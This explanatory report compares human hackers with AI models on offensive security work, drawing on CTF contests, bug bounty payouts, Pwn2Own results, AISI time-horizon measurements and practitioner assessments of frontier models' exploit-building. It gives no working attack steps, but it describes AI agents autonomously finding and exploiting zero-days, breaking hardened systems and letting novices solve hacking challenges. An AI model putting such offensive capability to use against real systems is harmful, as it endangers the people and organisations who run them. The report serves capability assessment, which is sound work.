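Contests offer larger comparisons on artificial targets. Teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text called flags. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest called NeuroGrid, which gave human-only teams and teams using AI agents 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges. It registered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams. People supervised the AI teams' agents, so the results don't measure autonomous work.

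Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster. Only one team, a human one, solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

Much of the overall gap comes from people who signed up but achieved little. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. If these figures cover the same teams as the 3.2-fold advantage, excluding teams that solved nothing reduces the advantage to about twofold.

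The fact that a human team finished first is also weaker evidence of greater human skill than it looks, because human teams far outnumbered AI teams. If both groups had been equally skilled, a human team would still have finished first about 90% of the time.

Between them, the AI teams solved 33 of the 36 challenges. The winning human team solved the other three, according to *Neurogrid CTF*, a contestant's account (0ca, 2025). But 0ca held back an agent to save money, so some of the AI teams' failures may reflect small budgets.

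Many contest entrants are beginners, so the average entrant is a poor substitute for a professional. At a Hack The Box contest in March 2025, fewer than half of the 8,129 registered human teams solved even one challenge. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) used the top 1% of those teams to judge how hard the tasks were.

Contests between people and AI are also becoming harder to interpret because top competitors now use agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Fifteen teams finished every challenge, up from three the year before. Pogorelec notes that the challenges and the entrants also changed, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

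Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always help. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that poor prompts and gaps in people's knowledge often held teams back. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, some challenges were very difficult for participants in 2025, even with eight hours and a chatbot. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. The agent has largely replaced the skill that such challenges were meant to measure.

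### Bug bounties and Pwn2Own

Companies still pay people to find vulnerabilities. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, paid researchers 26% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said routine findings were becoming harder to earn money from (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). In HackerOne's survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards.

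Sprague thinks people are still better than models at finding flaws that depend on how a business works. Suppose the photo kiosk refunds a customer who reports a smudged print, and separately offers a free reprint to anyone with a receipt. Each rule makes sense on its own, but a customer who uses both gets the money back and a new print. To notice this, a researcher has to understand what the pharmacy meant to allow.

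This is a plausible limit on models, but the survey shows only where researchers are looking, not that models fail there. HackerOne also earns its money by connecting companies with human researchers. Many of those researchers use AI, so the higher payouts don't reflect human work alone.

At Pwn2Own, a contest for exploiting products with zero-days, researchers won $1,298,250 for 47 different flaws over three days in May 2026, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. One team, DEVCORE, won $505,000 of that total. Expert teams could therefore still find and exploit many unknown flaws a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, the teams used the three days to demonstrate their attacks, so the results don't show how long the attacks took to build or how much AI helped.

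### Measuring tasks in human hours

AISI tracks progress by how long tasks take humans, which also allows a comparison with people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model would have a time horizon of four hours if it completed 70% of the tasks that take an expert one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take 16. The model itself might take much more or less than four hours to finish a four-hour task.

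Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, worked with ten security professionals and measured a time horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that pace had continued from February 2026, the best models would have reached about ten hours by December.

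AISI mostly uses a stricter standard, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In the example above, that would be between 15 minutes and an hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes by this measure. That figure can't be compared directly with Lyptus's three hours because the models, tasks and success rates all differ.

The human times behind these figures are less certain than they seem. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Experts could also differ widely in speed. If someone who had never seen a program took four hours to break into it, and its developer would have taken one, the model's apparent horizon would be four times longer using the first person's time.

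AISI also began to run out of long tasks. Only six were thought to take people eight hours or more, with the longest at 12 hours, and few of the six had been timed on people. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, but a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still solve all six about one time in twenty. The result therefore supports a 50% horizon of at least eight hours but can't establish an 80% horizon of that length.

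As with cyber ranges, AISI found that a larger token budget raises the measured horizon.

AISI says human experts need "many hours, days, or weeks" to attack whole networks like those its ranges imitate. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, so by that estimate it could be about as fast as an expert or many times faster.

According to Anthropic, penetration testers gave a similar estimate for Mythos Preview, saying that some of its exploits would have taken them weeks. One of its harder Linux exploits took the model less than a day. However, the testers were judging finished exploits, and nobody timed them on the same tasks. Many penetration testers spend more time on passwords and network settings than on operating system kernels, so a kernel specialist might have been faster.

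### What practitioners concluded

Bobby Holley of Mozilla made one of the strongest claims for Mythos Preview, writing in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that it was "every bit as capable" as the best security researchers, whose work Mozilla's staff have spent years studying. Mozilla had found no kind of vulnerability, however complex, that people could find and the model couldn't. It also hadn't seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

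These statements describe what people and the model can find, not how much they find. A model could recognise every kind of flaw and still miss half the flaws of each kind. An elite researcher could have found any one of the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, but there are too few such researchers to read all the code carefully, and Holley says this was the main limit on human review.

Holley expects future bugs to remain understandable because people designed Firefox in separate parts they could reason about. That might change if AI starts writing code too complicated for people to follow. The claim is also based on experience with one browser, and it covers finding flaws, not exploiting them.

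Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, was more impressed by how Mythos Preview exploited a V8 flaw from 2023. Lee had discussed the plan the model used with the person who wrote the original exploit. In a statement quoted by Cheng and colleagues, Lee says they "quickly dismissed" it because it was so complex, but the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly".

Holley's and Lee's views are more compatible than they first seem. Lee and the other expert had already thought of the plan, so humans were capable of coming up with it. The two experts rejected it because of the work involved and the risk of mistakes. In this case, the model's advantage was in carrying out the plan.

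Lee's co-author, David Brumley, was more cautious overall in an assessment for Bugcrowd in May. He thought Mythos Preview was comparable to a well-trained exploitation specialist and better at V8 than most security researchers would be, but not yet as good as the very best. For another V8 flaw, Mythos Preview built the first exploit for the type of processor in most PCs, which the people who reported the flaw had not managed to do. Bugcrowd sells training tasks to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Brumley made his assessment before GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in every ExploitBench task.

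### What tilts the comparisons

Companies publish their models' most impressive results. Lee's example was one of 41 flaws, and Mythos Preview failed to run its own code on more than half of them without coaching. Human results are also selective, since Pwn2Own's results show what the successful teams did but not how many researchers worked for months and found nothing to enter.

Old flaws create a less obvious bias, because a model can find flaws that people missed without being more capable than they are. Suppose human reviewers find 80 of a program's 100 flaws, and a model with the same ability but different blind spots then finds 16 of the remaining 20. Another group of people with different blind spots might have done just as well. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and AISLE's finds in OpenSSL are impressive, but they can't show by themselves that a model is better than a fresh team of experts.

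A model can also look worse if earlier searches have already found bugs in the same code, as may have happened with curl. A fair comparison would give people and models the same code that no one has searched for bugs, which is hard to arrange for widely used software.

Comparisons rarely give human researchers the same budget as the model. Anthropic spent up to $20,000 searching OpenBSD for vulnerabilities. At $60 an hour, that would pay a professional for 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Nobody has tested what a specialist would find in OpenBSD in that time, particularly one who could also spend some of the money on fuzzing.

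Published comparisons often leave out the human work that contributed to a model's results. People choose a target likely to produce interesting results, build the scaffold, and decide which findings are real. A human researcher does much of this alone. In the ARTEMIS study, people and agents had the same target and judges, which is one reason the study remains valuable even though the models it tested are now old.

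### Who is ahead

Neither side has a clear lead on the hardest single attacks. In May, Brumley still ranked the best V8 experts above Mythos Preview. Since then, Astra has broken a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests, and it has found and exploited zero-days in V8. Top human teams achieve similar results at Pwn2Own. Settling the question would require giving Astra and one of those teams the same product and amount of time.

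Models can work on a wider range of software than human researchers. The same model can work on kernels, browsers, encryption libraries and smart contracts, while a person may need years of training to exploit V8 alone. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was above its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Part of that increase probably came from organisations searching harder, but a small number of human specialists could not have covered so much code so quickly. The main doubts are about flaws in business rules, where there is less evidence of what models can do.

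The best models are also faster at well-defined technical tasks. They can build exploits in hours that testers say would take them weeks, and their owners can run many copies at once. This advantage is fairly recent. In the ARTEMIS study, the better agent produced nine valid findings in ten hours, while two of the professionals produced 13. When people have to check the results of a search, their checking is still the slow part.

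Whether models are cheaper than human researchers depends on the task. ARTEMIS was only slightly cheaper per finding than a professional when it performed at a similar level. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could take control of Zero Energy, typically for $168, which would pay for less than three hours of a penetration tester's time. This is strong evidence that models are cheaper for this kind of attack. Their advantage is less clear for rare flaws in well-tested code, because a team may have to pay for a thousand runs to find one flaw and then pay people to check the other runs' results.

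People are more reliable than models at deciding what deserves attention. The gap between them in false reports has narrowed since the ARTEMIS study, and outside reviewers have confirmed that nearly all the Anthropic findings they checked were real bugs. But maintainers, including curl's, often rate those bugs as less serious than the models do.

Neither people nor models can be relied on to find every vulnerability. A commenter in the online discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* pointed out that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview had searched it. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but none found more than 13, so a university that had hired only one of them would have missed at least 36.
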